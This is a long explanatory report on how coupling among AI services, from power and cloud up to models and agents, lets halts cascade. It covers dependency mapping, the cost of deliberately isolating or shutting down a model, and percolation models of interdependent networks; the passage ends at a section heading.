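# Measuring how coupling among AI services turns local halts into cascades

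## Halts, dependencies and cascades among AI services

An AI service is a running system that supplies AI output to people or to other software. Examples include a model that programs can query over the internet, a chatbot, and an agent that books travel. Most AI services need a model from another company, the model needs rented computers, and the computers need electricity, so when one part stops, the parts that rely on it may stop too. A cascade is a sequence of stoppages in which earlier ones cause later ones. Operators measure cascades to learn how far an accidental outage will spread. The same measurements matter to anyone who may have to switch off a particular AI system and wants to know what else would stop.

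### One request through seven layers

The layers of an AI service, from the bottom up, are power, data centre, cloud, model, gateway, application and agent. Suppose an airline customer uses a help window to ask to move her flight to Thursday. Her message reaches an agent, a program that uses a model to plan steps and carries them out through other software. The agent runs inside an application, here the airline's customer-service product, which adds her booking record and the airline's instructions and sends everything to a model. The request may pass through a gateway, which forwards it to whichever model the airline has chosen. The model runs on servers that its provider rents from a cloud company, in a data centre that draws power from the grid. When the reply comes back, the agent looks for seats on Thursday and sends another request. A rebooking may take a dozen such round trips, and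 a halt partway through could leave the customer with her old seat cancelled and no new one.

Several companies usually share this work. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the cloud provider hosts the agent's environment, the model provider controls the model, the makers of outside tools run their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies the code and the sensitive data. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that one firm can hold several of these roles at once. A cloud company, for example, may also train models and sell applications. This makes measurement awkward because, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), no party necessarily has a view of the entire chain. The airline may well not know which data centre its help window depends on.

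Many of the dependency paths among AI services meet at the model layer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only nine explicitly let users choose among providers.

A fault in the bottom layer can spread to the top. On 26 December 2024, a power failure in a cloud provider's data centre took databases in that region offline. OpenAI reported that error rates passed 90% on ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and many of its interfaces for developers. Its text completions interface kept working, presumably because it did not need those databases. OpenAI had copies of its data in other regions, but switching a whole region over required manual work by the cloud provider, and its services fully recovered only after the provider had restored the region.

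### What counts as a halt

A service halts when it stops supplying usable output, whether because it failed or because someone deliberately stopped it. *Availability*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, counts both scheduled and unscheduled interruptions against a service's availability, which is the share of time in which it performs its function. The guide advises against excluding planned maintenance from the calculation, since users will probably want the service during those hours too.

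A halt can be partial. In the December 2024 outage some requests still got through, so anyone who counts halts has to set a threshold (half of all requests failing, say) and apply it to each service separately, because one company's services may be affected differently. Output that arrives on time but is wrong is harder to classify. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) describes silent degradation, in which conditions shift or the provider changes the model, and the answers keep coming in the expected format but become less and less correct. Shelby proposes that firms decide beforehand how bad the output must get before they treat the model as failed. Halts of this kind won't appear in an outage log that records only unavailability.

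A dependency links a supplier to a service that needs it. A dependency graph shows each dependency as an arrow from supplier to user, and halts travel along the arrows. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a supplier "upstream" of its users. They separate first-order dependencies, where the supplier serves the user directly, from second-order ones, where it serves one of the user's suppliers. The airline's help window has a first-order dependency on its model and a second-order one on the electricity, databases and servers behind the model. Two services can also need each other, which Lewis and Petit call an interdependency. A cloud company and a model would be interdependent if the company's engineers used the model to diagnose faults and the model ran on the company's servers.

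Coupling covers both how many dependencies link services and how likely a service is to halt when one it depends on halts. If a model has ten dependents and each halts one time in ten when the model does, the model's halt causes one further halt on average. If each halts nine times in ten, the average is nine, even though the dependency graph is the same.

Reach is the number of other services that halt after one service halts. The closest measure the graph provides is the number of descendants, which Cen and colleagues define as everything reached by following the arrows from a supplier, down to the end-users. Their graph links organisations rather than services, but descendants are counted the same way. This count equals reach if every arrow passes the halt on, but many arrows do not.

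### Needing every supplier, or any one of them

Whether a halt spreads along a dependency depends first on whether the dependency is hard or soft. Losing a hard dependency halts the service, while losing a soft one only degrades it. AWS's *Classifying dependencies as hard or soft* gives a main database, a payment gateway and a login service as typical hard dependencies, and a recommendation engine as a soft one. Shelby uses a finer scale for AI components. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model within acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as clerks or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if losing it halts the service. Shelby calls a fallback fictional if the manual process it assumes has deteriorated or closed, and a dependency with a fictional fallback is irreducible even if the firm's register labels it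 otherwise.

A service with several suppliers may need all of them or any one of them, and the arithmetic is very different. If it needs all, and they fail independently, its availability is at most the product of theirs and its own. AWS works through a system designed for 99.99% availability with two hard dependencies, each also at 99.99%:

0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.9997

That is about 2.6 hours of downtime a year, where each part alone would have 52 minutes. If the service can run on either of two suppliers, both must be down at once for it to halt, so the chances of failure multiply instead. With two suppliers at 99.9%:

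1 − (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.999999

Two suppliers that are each down for almost nine hours a year together leave the service without a supplier for about half a minute.

The second result depends heavily on the assumption that the suppliers fail independently. Suppose half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud region that both use. They are then down together for at least 0.05% of the time, which is more than four hours a year and about five hundred times the calculated figure. The service also depends on the gateway that switches between them, and a gateway with 99.99% availability adds 52 minutes of downtime a year by itself. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that even the simple product of availabilities gives only a rough order of magnitude, because suppliers often do better than their published targets.

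In an invented example, one cloud region hosts two models, A and B. A tutoring site and an insurer's claims agent need model A, a translation tool needs model B, and a help desk can use either. Model A has three descendants but a reach of two, because the help desk can switch to B. Model B has two descendants and a reach of one. If both models halt together, four services halt too, one more than the sum of the two reaches, because the help desk has no model left to use. Adding up the reach of single components can therefore understate how many services halt when several components fail at once.

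### How services come to stop together

In the simplest case, one service stops working because another has halted. If a tutoring site relies only on model A and model A goes down, pupils see an error page.

Services can also stop together because of a shared cause, without any of them halting another. Suppose the teams behind models A and B install the same faulty encryption update on the same night. Both models stop within minutes, and repairing A does not restore B. The same event can count as a shared cause or a cascade, depending on what the graph includes. If the cloud region fails and stops both models, a graph that includes the region shows a cascade from one supplier to two dependents, while a graph of only models and applications shows two unconnected services stopping at the same time.

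The third mechanism is load shift, in which work moves from a halted service to a working one and may overload it. When model A halts, the help desk sends its questions to model B. If B has little spare capacity, it slows, starts to reject requests and finally halts. The translation tool then goes down, although it never depended on A. This is also a cascade, because A's halt caused B's. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its engineers' handbook on running large systems, names overload as the most common cause of cascading failures. In its example, a cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until a second cluster fails and the load rises to 1,200. The surviving servers run out of resources and begin to crash, and the rate of successful answers drops well below 1,000.

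Load shift can extend a service's reach beyond its descendants. In the invented network, no arrow leads from model A to model B, so B is not a descendant of A. Yet if B fails under the extra work, A's reach rises from two to five, which is everything in the network except the cloud region. Whether B fails depends on its spare capacity, which the arrows do not show. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, note that when halts spread only through fixed dependencies, the final outcome depends only on the network's layout, whereas under overload it also depends on the order in which components fail.

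The mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that when critical infrastructure services fail together, this shows a correlation but does not by itself demonstrate a cascade. For example, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that public information had not confirmed a common cause. One incident can also combine mechanisms. On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes failures cascading from there through critical systems. A customer who used both ChatGPT and the developer interface would have seen what looked like a single shared cause.

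### Halting a service on purpose

Unlike an accident, a deliberate halt gives the operator a chance to prepare. The operator can pick a quiet hour, cut off a small share of users first to see what breaks, and warn dependents in time for them to arrange a fallback. The retirement of old models is the most orderly example. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and names a replacement for each. On 30 September 2026, the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. It retired the old model on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail. Some partner clouds set their own retirement dates, so a model can be unavailable on one platform while still running on another.

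The available controls determine how finely an operator can stage a halt. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but none for four agents that act autonomously. Some business platforms only let operators stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, stopping one misbehaving agent also stops the well-behaved ones, even if they do not depend on it.

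Despite these advantages, a deliberate halt may have to last for weeks or permanently, whereas ChatGPT recovered from the December 2024 power failure in under eight hours. Dependencies change during a long halt. AWS describes soft dependencies as ones whose absence a service can tolerate "for some period of time", so a dependency that is soft for an afternoon may be hard over a month. An insurer's clerks can cover for the claims agent by working overtime for two days, but probably not for two months. A halt of several weeks also gives developers time to rebuild an application around another model, which removes a hard dependency.

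Retirements are an easy test of how well dependent services cope with a halt, because those services get two months' warning and a close substitute from the same supplier. A halt ordered because a model is found to be dangerous, as in proposals for emergency shutdown, could come with as little warning as a power failure and last as long as a retirement, and the closest substitutes might have the same fault.

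### The difficulty of isolating one component

Isolating a component means deliberately cutting it off from everything it serves or can act on. The central question is whether one can estimate in advance, from the dependency graph, how hard this would be. A useful estimate must include which services the halt would reach, how long each would be down, and the resulting loss in money, unfinished work or harm to people. A component's isolation cost is the total loss from isolating it for a stated time, after accounting for fallbacks.

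Reach alone can be a badly misleading measure of what a halt costs. Suppose model A, which has a reach of two, is isolated for 48 hours, and the tutoring site loses $100 an hour and the claims agent $2,000. The tutoring site loses $4,800 in total. If clerks take over after four hours and do three quarters of the agent's work, the claims side loses $30,000. If the insurer has let the clerks go, the claims side loses $96,000. The total cost is then almost three times as high, although the graph and the reach are the same.

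## Mapping which services depend on which

To draw a dependency graph, the analyst sets a boundary, chooses what counts as a node, collects the arrows, labels each arrow hard or soft, records the fallbacks and dates the result. Each step affects the reach that the graph predicts, as a small invented network shows.

### A network of eight services

M and N are rival models, and L is a login service. Five other services depend on them, directly or indirectly:

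| Service | What it is | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| T | Translation tool | M |
| U | University tutoring service | M and L |
| V | Video-captioning site | T |
| R | Router that forwards requests to a model | M or N |
| S | Support desk | R and L |

If M halts and the analyst follows every arrow, the halt passes from M to T, U and R, then from T to V and from R to S, so the predicted reach is five services. But R can send its requests to N instead. If the analyst counts N as R's fallback, R and S keep running and the predicted reach is three services (T, U and V).

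The arrows alone do not show which of these two counts is correct. U and R each have two arrows pointing at them and would look the same in a drawing, although U needs both of its suppliers and R needs only one. The analyst has to record that difference separately for each service, and most of the data used to draw the arrows does not include it.

### Boundary, nodes, labels and date

The map's boundary determines which suppliers appear on it. If M and N share a cloud region, a map that stops at the models hides this and makes N look like a sound fallback for R. How far down the map should go depends on its purpose. Someone planning to switch off M mainly needs to know which services depend on it and what their fallbacks depend on. Someone worried about accidents also needs the map to include the cloud region and probably the power supply.

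A node in the map can be an organisation, a product or a running service. Organisations are the easiest to find in documents, but they rarely halt as a whole. OpenAI did not, even during the power failure of December 2024. Products are better nodes, but one product may run as separate copies in several regions, and only one copy may fail. For predicting halts, the best node is usually the running service in a particular place, though this makes the map much larger and means it needs more upkeep.

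Since a soft dependency can become hard during a long halt, each label needs a duration, such as "soft for up to four hours". A fallback entry should state the substitute, how long switching takes, and when someone last tried it.

The date of a dependency map matters because maps become outdated as dependencies change. *The Dependency Black Hole* (Zabardast, Paudel and Gonzalez-Huerta, 2026) cites an analysis of 17 releases of Spinnaker, a tool for deploying software, in which dependencies increased by 28.6%.

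### Arrows from traces, code and contracts

Request traces, which record which service called which while handling a request, come closest to showing what a running service uses. Khan and Farea (2026), in *eIRWR*, turned traces from a production cluster at the Chinese company Alibaba into three graphs, the largest with 24,952 services and 87,914 arrows. Each arrow runs from a caller to the service it calls, so anyone following a halt has to reverse the arrows.

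A trace contains only the calls that happened during the recording, which for the largest graph lasted three minutes. Khan and Farea rebuilt that graph from parts of the records to time their software. The first 100,000 records yielded 3,971 services, the first five million yielded 17,468, and the complete set yielded 24,368 even after they dropped calls with no response time. A billing job that runs once a month would probably be missing, as would R's connection to N if M was healthy during those three minutes. Some experimenters who test systems by making components fail also start from graphs extracted from traces, so they can miss dependencies in the same way.

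Call counts are also a poor guide to which arrows are hard. Khan and Farea weight each arrow by the share of the caller's requests that travel along it. If the tutoring service U calls L once per session and M fifty times, the arrow to M gets far more weight, even though U cannot run without either.

Source code should contain even the connections that no request has used yet, but extracting them is difficult. For *Network Centrality as a New Perspective on Microservice Architecture*, Bakhtin, Esposito and colleagues (2025) chose the extraction tool that was most reliable in their trials and ran it on 112 open-source Java projects, but got usable graphs from only 24. The tool crashed on 11 projects. On 26 it found only links to infrastructure such as message buses, and on another 15 it found only databases, no connections, or nothing at all. The remaining 36 graphs were unusable because they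 had far fewer than the N − 1 arrows needed to connect N components. A map drawn from code alone is therefore likely to understate how far a halt could spread.

Contracts can reveal a supplier that a firm pays for but has not yet needed to use, such as a reserve model. In the EU, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The three European financial authorities began with data from these registers when they designated the suppliers they consider critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from the EU's securities regulator. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the 19 designated suppliers include large cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and makers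 of financial technology. One criterion for designation is whether suitable alternatives exist, so the regulators have to consider fallbacks as well as dependencies.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future, but set no timetable. A harder problem for mapping is that a bank may get its model through another software supplier. The bank's contract then names that supplier, so the map misses the bank's dependence on the model unless someone also records the model's developer as a subcontractor.

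Supplier registers also leave out the systems a firm runs for itself. The first annual report under the law attributes a third of technology failures to outside parties, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Most of the rest presumably began inside the firms, in systems with no supplier contract to record.

### Mapping an industry from public documents

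No outsider can obtain traces, code and contracts for the whole AI industry, so Cen and colleagues used public documents to build the map they published in November 2026. They started with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each provider and each month since November 2022, their software ran Google searches that combined the provider's name with words such as "partnership", "acquisition" and "licensing". Some searches covered the whole web, and others only TechCrunch, VentureBeat or Yahoo Finance. They collected over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

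A language model then read every document twice and listed each relationship it found between two named actors, along with its type, its direction, and whether it was established, proposed or over. After removing irrelevant and unclear entries, Cen and colleagues had 100,079 relationships among 15,406 distinct names. They merged spelling variants and corporate families (DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google), which reduced the names to 9,699 actors. Dropping every actor with fewer than three relationships left 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges (links between actors).

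Cen and colleagues count a tie once per type for every month in which a document reports it, so the graph has more edges than distinct pairs, of which there are at most 20,228. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together as investor and investment in 48 months, as partners in 47 and as supplier and customer in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 edges. A tie that journalists write about often therefore adds more edges than one they ignore, whatever its importance to running services.

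To check the extraction, Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with their sources. In 45 cases the article title, both names, the type and the status were correct. They could not verify four others because of dead links, a page that had changed and an article in Russian. The remaining one described a completed investment as proposed. One error in 46 checkable cases is a good result, but with a sample this small the true error rate could still be around a tenth. The check also did not measure how many relationships the searches missed.

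Direction was not among the checked fields, though it matters most for cascades. The dataset also uses two conventions for it. The arrow runs from supplier to user when one firm supplies another, but from user to supplier when one firm builds on another's product without a described deal. SK Group, for example, points to NVIDIA because its chipmaker uses NVIDIA's software to simulate factories, but a halt would spread from NVIDIA to SK Group. Partnerships count in both directions. Before calculating reach from this dataset, an analyst has to reverse the arrows that run from user to supplier and decide how to treat partnerships.

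### The leader depends on the measure

Network researchers have many ways of scoring how central a node is. Cen and colleagues applied several, once to all the main kinds of tie (including investments, partnerships and personnel links) and once to supply ties only:

| Measure | What raises an actor's score | Leader, all main ties | Leader, supply ties only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many ties in either direction | Google (1,345) | Google (426) |
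| PageRank | Ties from other high-scoring actors | OpenAI (0.051) | OpenAI (0.033) |
| Betweenness | Lying on the shortest paths between other actors | Google (0.163) | Google (0.072) |
| Two-hop descendants | Many actors within two arrows downstream | NVIDIA (1,817) | Google (1,019) |
| SpringRank | Sitting upstream of other actors | – | TSMC (1.60) |

SpringRank orders actors so that, as far as possible, suppliers rank above the actors they supply. It works even when the graph contains loops. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, ranks first across all supply ties. When Cen and colleagues keep only ties that involve models, Together AI, a company that hosts models, ranks first (0.90), just ahead of Amazon (0.89).

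Descendants are the most relevant of these measures for predicting halts because they follow the arrows downstream. Degree counts a large buyer the same as a large supplier. PageRank, in its usual form, passes scores along the arrows, so on a graph that runs from supplier to user it tends to rank the customers of important suppliers highly. This would explain why NVIDIA, which sells much more to the AI industry than it buys, ranks second on PageRank across all main ties but only eighth among the listed actors on supply ties.

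The descendant counts hardly separate one large actor from another. On supply ties, Google has 1,019 two-hop descendants, Amazon 1,018 and NVIDIA 1,017, so a single misread article could change which company ranks first. xAI has less than a sixth as many ties as Google across the main types but two thirds as many two-hop descendants, because nearly every sizeable company has a tie to some hub, and the hub has ties to everybody else. The published counts also cover only the 15 actors with the highest degree, which leaves out TSMC.

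### From business ties to operational dependencies

If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, every model now running could keep running on the chips already installed. The effects on the AI industry would appear over months, as data centres failed to get new hardware. Maps of business ties use the same kind of arrow for chips, optical fibre, data labelling and live access to a model, although only losing live access would normally stop a service within minutes. Amazon's stake in Anthropic connects the two firms closely, but an outage of a shareholder's website doesn't take a chatbot offline.

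Even ties that involve live models need interpretation. Cen and colleagues record that OpenAI supplies Google Cloud, because OpenAI distributes its models there. But a halt in Google Cloud also cuts off the model for customers who reach it that way, so the map needs an arrow in the other direction too. Cen and colleagues also record that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud, so a direct arrow between OpenAI and ByteDance would leave out Microsoft, an intermediate supplier. They record that IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger one, a dependency that might be soft for most of IBM's clients and hard for a few.

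Each document describes a tie only as it stood on the document's date. An April 2026 article describes the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as no longer exclusive, while another entry in the dataset still lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology. An analyst who combined four years of documents into one graph would include ties that no longer exist.

Cen and colleagues also divide the network into communities, groups of actors with many ties among themselves, and find that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have the most neighbours outside their own community. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of such actors. This is plausible, but reported business ties cannot establish it. A tie is an operational dependency only if a running service calls the supplier and gets worse or stops when the supplier doesn't respond. The public map is most useful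 for deciding where to look for evidence of such dependencies.

### Inside one product: 267 microservices

Companies can examine their own systems far more closely. Zabardast and colleagues studied an industrial product made of 267 microservices, which are small programs that teams can deploy separately and that together do the work of one large application. The company chose to remain anonymous. Their graph combined dependencies of three kinds:

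- Compile-time dependencies, such as a shared software library that goes into a service when developers build it.
- Run-time dependencies, which matter while the service is operating.
- Task dependencies, taken from the company's issue tracker, where one piece of work may involve several services and teams.

Run-time, compile-time and task dependencies have different uses in tracing halts. A run-time dependency can pass on a halt directly. A shared library cannot halt in the same sense, because each service has its own copy, but a bug in the library can stop all the services that use it together, so compile-time arrows are useful for finding shared causes. A task dependency may show only that two teams have to coordinate their changes. Zabardast and colleagues combined all three, which made sense because they were interested in how hard the system is to change as well as how faults spread.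 Someone calculating reach should keep the three types in separate layers.

Most of the 267 services had only a few dependencies, but a small number, which Zabardast and colleagues call "dependency magnets", had far more dependents than the typical service. These included services that check identities and access rights, shared platform services such as configuration, and common points of integration. New services tended to connect to them early, and some services that began as thin adapters around a magnet gradually took on wider coordinating roles. The study does not give separate counts for the three kinds of dependency, so it cannot show how many dependencies a map built from one source would miss.

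It does offer a good procedure for checking a map. Every two weeks the researchers took their latest graphs, ranked lists and example paths to the company's teams. They asked whether any major services or connections were missing, and whether the concentration might come from how they had extracted the data. When someone disagreed, the researchers rechecked their data processing, for instance whether they had matched a service's names correctly. An analyst of AI services could do the same, beginning with login and configuration services, where a missing connection is likely to matter most. However, staff cannot point out a dependency that nobody knows about, such as the undocumented one between cloud regions that the AWS outage of October 2025 exposed.

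### How often a service contains a failure

Hard and soft are the two ends of a scale. Khan and Farea give each service a number between 0 and 1, which they call its resilience factor: the probability that the service deals with a failure itself, so that its own users see little or no effect. It might stop waiting after a time limit, return a stored answer, or use a circuit breaker, which is software that temporarily stops calls to a failing supplier. Writing c for this containment probability, and assuming that each service contains failures independently, the chance that a failure gets through a chain of k services is:

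(1 − c)^k

With c = 0.1, the failure gets through five services 59% of the time and through ten services 35% of the time. With c = 0.5, the figures are 3% and 0.1%.

Khan and Farea set this probability at a base value of 0.1 rather than measuring it, and leave learning it from past incidents to future work. Their aim was to find the service that started an incident, by spreading suspicion through the graph from the services with visible symptoms. The success of their method is no evidence for the value of 0.1. They prove that giving every service the same containment probability produces exactly the same ranking of suspects as leaving containment out and adjusting the rate at which the search restarts. In the full version, containment falls as a service shows more distress, which is realistic, but varying the strength of this effect changed the accuracy score by less than 0.01 on a scale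 from 0 to 1.

An operator with good incident records could estimate containment directly. If a supplier has failed 20 times and the service kept working in 15 of those cases, the estimate is 0.75. With so few cases, the true value could be from about 0.5 to 0.9, and most AI services have been through fewer than 20 supplier failures.

One number per service is also crude. The support desk S might keep working for an hour without L, because users who have already signed in can stay signed in, but not for a minute without R. A separate probability for each arrow would capture this difference but require estimating many more numbers.

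### Loops in the graph

Many methods for analysing dependencies assume that the graph has no loops, meaning that following the arrows from a service never leads back to it. This assumption lets the analyst order the services, with suppliers before users, and process each one once.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) use such a graph to oversee AI agents in financial firms. When an agent fails its behavioural tests, their system blocks every agent downstream of it. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten in operation. They prove that the affected agents are always exactly those downstream of the failed one, but this follows from their rule, which blocks all downstream agents whether or not the failure would have harmed them. The proof does not show how far a real failure would spread.

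Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real agent systems often contain loops, for example when agents correct their own work or take several turns in a conversation. To handle these, they make a separate copy of each looping agent for every round, up to a fixed maximum, and draw arrows only from earlier rounds to later ones, which restores the order. The analyst then has to treat all copies of an agent as one when counting reach.

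Loops are common in ordinary software too. Khan and Farea simulated 200 incidents on each of their three Alibaba graphs, sending a fault from its source back through the services that call it. The fault returned to its source in 41, 45 and 61 of the incidents (20.5% to 30.5%), because some services call themselves or one another in a circle.

Removing an arrow to break a loop can seriously distort the predicted reach of a halt. Suppose that in the network of eight services, L begins to use M to screen suspicious sign-ins, while M's servers check their access rights through L. Both dependencies are hard. If L halts, so do M, T, U, V and S, for a reach of five. If the analyst deletes the arrow from L to M, L's predicted reach falls to two, U and S. Deleting the arrow from M to L instead leaves L's figure correct but gives M a reach of three, when it should also be five. It is safer to keep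 both arrows and treat L and M as a single block, because a halt in either one stops the other.

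## Calculating spread with percolation models

Following the arrows of a dependency graph shows how far one particular halt could spread. Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, can be used to calculate how much of the rest of a network still works when a given share of its nodes fail at random. The calculation needs only summary figures, such as the average number of links per node, so it doesn't require a complete map of the network. But the analyst has to make strong assumptions about what keeps a node working, and these suit some networks much better than others.

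### One network

In a percolation calculation, two linked nodes can pass something, such as electricity or messages, in either direction, whereas an arrow in a dependency graph points only one way. The analyst removes nodes at random, along with their links, until only a share p remains. The survivors fall into clusters, groups of nodes that can still reach one another. While p is high, one giant cluster contains most of the survivors. As p falls, this cluster shrinks, and below some threshold only small fragments remain. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) explains that researchers treat the existence of the giant cluster as a proxy for whether the network functions.

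The simplest case is a random network, in which links join pairs of nodes purely by chance and each node has k links on average. Let P be the share of the original nodes that end up in the giant cluster. A node belongs to the cluster if it survived the removal, which has probability p, and if at least one of its neighbours belongs too. On average a node has kP neighbours in the cluster. Because the links are random, this number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that it is zero is exp(−kP). So:

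P = p(1 − exp(−kP))

P = 0 always satisfies this equation, but a positive solution exists only if p is greater than 1/k. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives this threshold for a single random network. With k = 4, the giant cluster holds about 40% of the original nodes when half are gone and 9% when 70% are gone, and it disappears at 75%. The cluster shrinks without a sudden drop, so an operator who tracked it would have some warning.

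### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, asked what happens when two such networks rely on each other. Their model, which appeared in *Nature* in 2010, is the starting point for most later work. One can think of network A as power stations and network B as the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer for control, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity, so if either partner fails, the other does too. Within each network, a node works only while it belongs to the giant cluster. A failure then spreads as follows:

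1. A share 1 − p of the stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
2. The surviving stations split into clusters. Those outside the giant cluster fail, along with their partners.
3. The computers have different links from the stations, so these losses break up the computer network in different places. Computers outside its giant cluster fail, along with their partners.
4. The new losses cut off more stations, and failures go back and forth until no more nodes drop out or nothing is left.

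Buldyrev and colleagues give an equation for each stage. For two random networks with k = 4, the equations produce these shares of the original nodes still working:

| After stage | 35% removed at the start | 40% removed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 11 | 46% | 25% |
| 13 | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

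A cascade that would soon have stopped becomes a complete collapse when the damage is five percentage points greater. During the collapse's long middle period, each stage removes only one or two per cent of the nodes, so anyone who saw only those stages might conclude that the cascade was dying out. Valdez and colleagues argue that an operator who recognised this plateau could stop the cascade with few resources.

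The final state can also be found without following the stages, as Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, showed. They merged each pair of partners into one node with two sets of links. To belong to the final cluster, this node needs a neighbour in the cluster through its A links and also one through its B links. In random networks these two chances are independent, so the bracket from the single-network equation appears twice:

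P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Son and colleagues write the same equation for the surviving nodes only, as S = (1 − exp(−zS))². Here z = kp is the average number of links per node after the removal, and P = pS.

To find the threshold, write u for kP, the average number of neighbours that a node has in the cluster. The equation becomes:

kp = u / (1 − exp(−u))²

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of about 2.4554 when exp(u) = 1 + 2u, which gives u ≈ 1.2564. If kp is below that minimum, no positive u solves the equation and no giant cluster can survive. The threshold is therefore p ≈ 2.4554/k, where the cluster still holds a share 1.2564/k of the original nodes. For one network, the expression is u / (1 − exp(−u)), which falls to 1 as u approaches zero. Its threshold is therefore p = 1/k, and its cluster shrinks to zero as p falls to that value.

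With k = 4, the coupled pair survives only until about 39% of nodes have gone, compared with 75% for one network. The cluster still contains about 31% of the original nodes just above the threshold, but disappears below it. This jump occurs because a small cluster cannot sustain itself. If the cluster held 1% of all nodes, a node would have about a 4% chance of a neighbour in it through one set of links, but only a 0.15% chance through both, so the cluster would shrink until it vanished.

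The jump is sharp only in an infinitely large network. In a finite one, Buldyrev and colleagues found that the range of damage in which either outcome is possible narrows in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of nodes. If each of 100 nodes fails independently with a probability of 39%, typically between 34 and 44 fail, and the pair may survive or collapse. With 100,000 nodes, the share that fails is typically within about 0.15 percentage points of 39%. Larger networks also take longer to collapse. Havlin and colleagues report that the average number of stages at the threshold grows as the fourth root of N.

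### Weaker coupling, spare suppliers and hubs

In practice, some nodes can do without the other network. Havlin and colleagues give the example of servers with emergency power supplies. If only a share q of the nodes in each network depend on a partner, Son and colleagues' equation becomes:

S = (1 − exp(−zS))(1 − q exp(−zS))

This describes the fully coupled pair when q = 1 and a single network when q = 0. The collapse is abrupt if q is above 1/3 and gradual if it is below. Nodes without a partner need only one set of links, so they can hold even a small cluster together.

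The one-third limit does not hold in general. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, studied a case in which every node in B depends on A, only some nodes in A depend on B, and the initial damage strikes A alone. For sufficiently dense networks with equal average degrees, the collapse became abrupt once about 21% of A's nodes depended on B. They also found that failures still pass back and forth between the networks in stages when the collapse is gradual. An operator whose services are weakly coupled would still face a cascade, but without the sudden loss at the end.

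The original model assumes that partners are paired, which is quite favourable. If station a depends on computer b, then b depends on a and on no other station, so losing a pair directly disables nothing else. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) also covers the case where b depends on a different station, which depends on a different computer, and so on. Two networks that depend on each other completely in this way collapse after the loss of a single node, however many links they have.

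Spare suppliers counteract this. *Multilayer Networks* (2013) describes a version of the model in which a node fails only when all the nodes that support it in the other network have failed. Gao and colleagues' general equation covers this version too. In one example, two random networks have k = 4, every node has randomly chosen suppliers in the other network, and the initial damage strikes only one network. With one supplier per node, any initial damage makes both networks collapse. With two, the networks survive until the initial damage removes about 39% of the nodes in the network it strikes, and with three, about 55%. Two random suppliers therefore protect the networks about as well as one exclusive partner.

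Adding more networks makes collapse easier. If each node has to belong to the giant cluster in three fully coupled random networks, the bracket in the equation appears three times. With k = 4, the system then collapses after losing about 23% of its nodes, and the cluster drops from 48% to nothing. For partly coupled networks that each depend on the same number m of others, Gao and colleagues found that the total number of networks makes no difference. As long as coupling is weak enough for a gradual collapse, the threshold is:

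p = 1 / (k(1 − q)^m)

When k = 4 and q = 0.2, networks that each depend on one other network survive until each has lost 69% of its nodes. The threshold falls to 61% if each depends on two others and 51% if each depends on three.

A single network with a few hubs, nodes with far more links than most, withstands random failures better than one whose links are evenly spread, because most failures strike nodes with few links and the hubs keep the rest connected. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for coupled networks. Among pairs with the same average of four links per node, the more unequal networks collapsed after smaller losses. A hub fails when its partner in the other network fails, and that partner may have only one or two links. This explanation assumes that nodes are paired at random. A large model provider probably rents from a large cloud company, so the result may not hold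 for networks like the AI industry, where hubs tend to depend on other hubs.

### Partners close together and far apart

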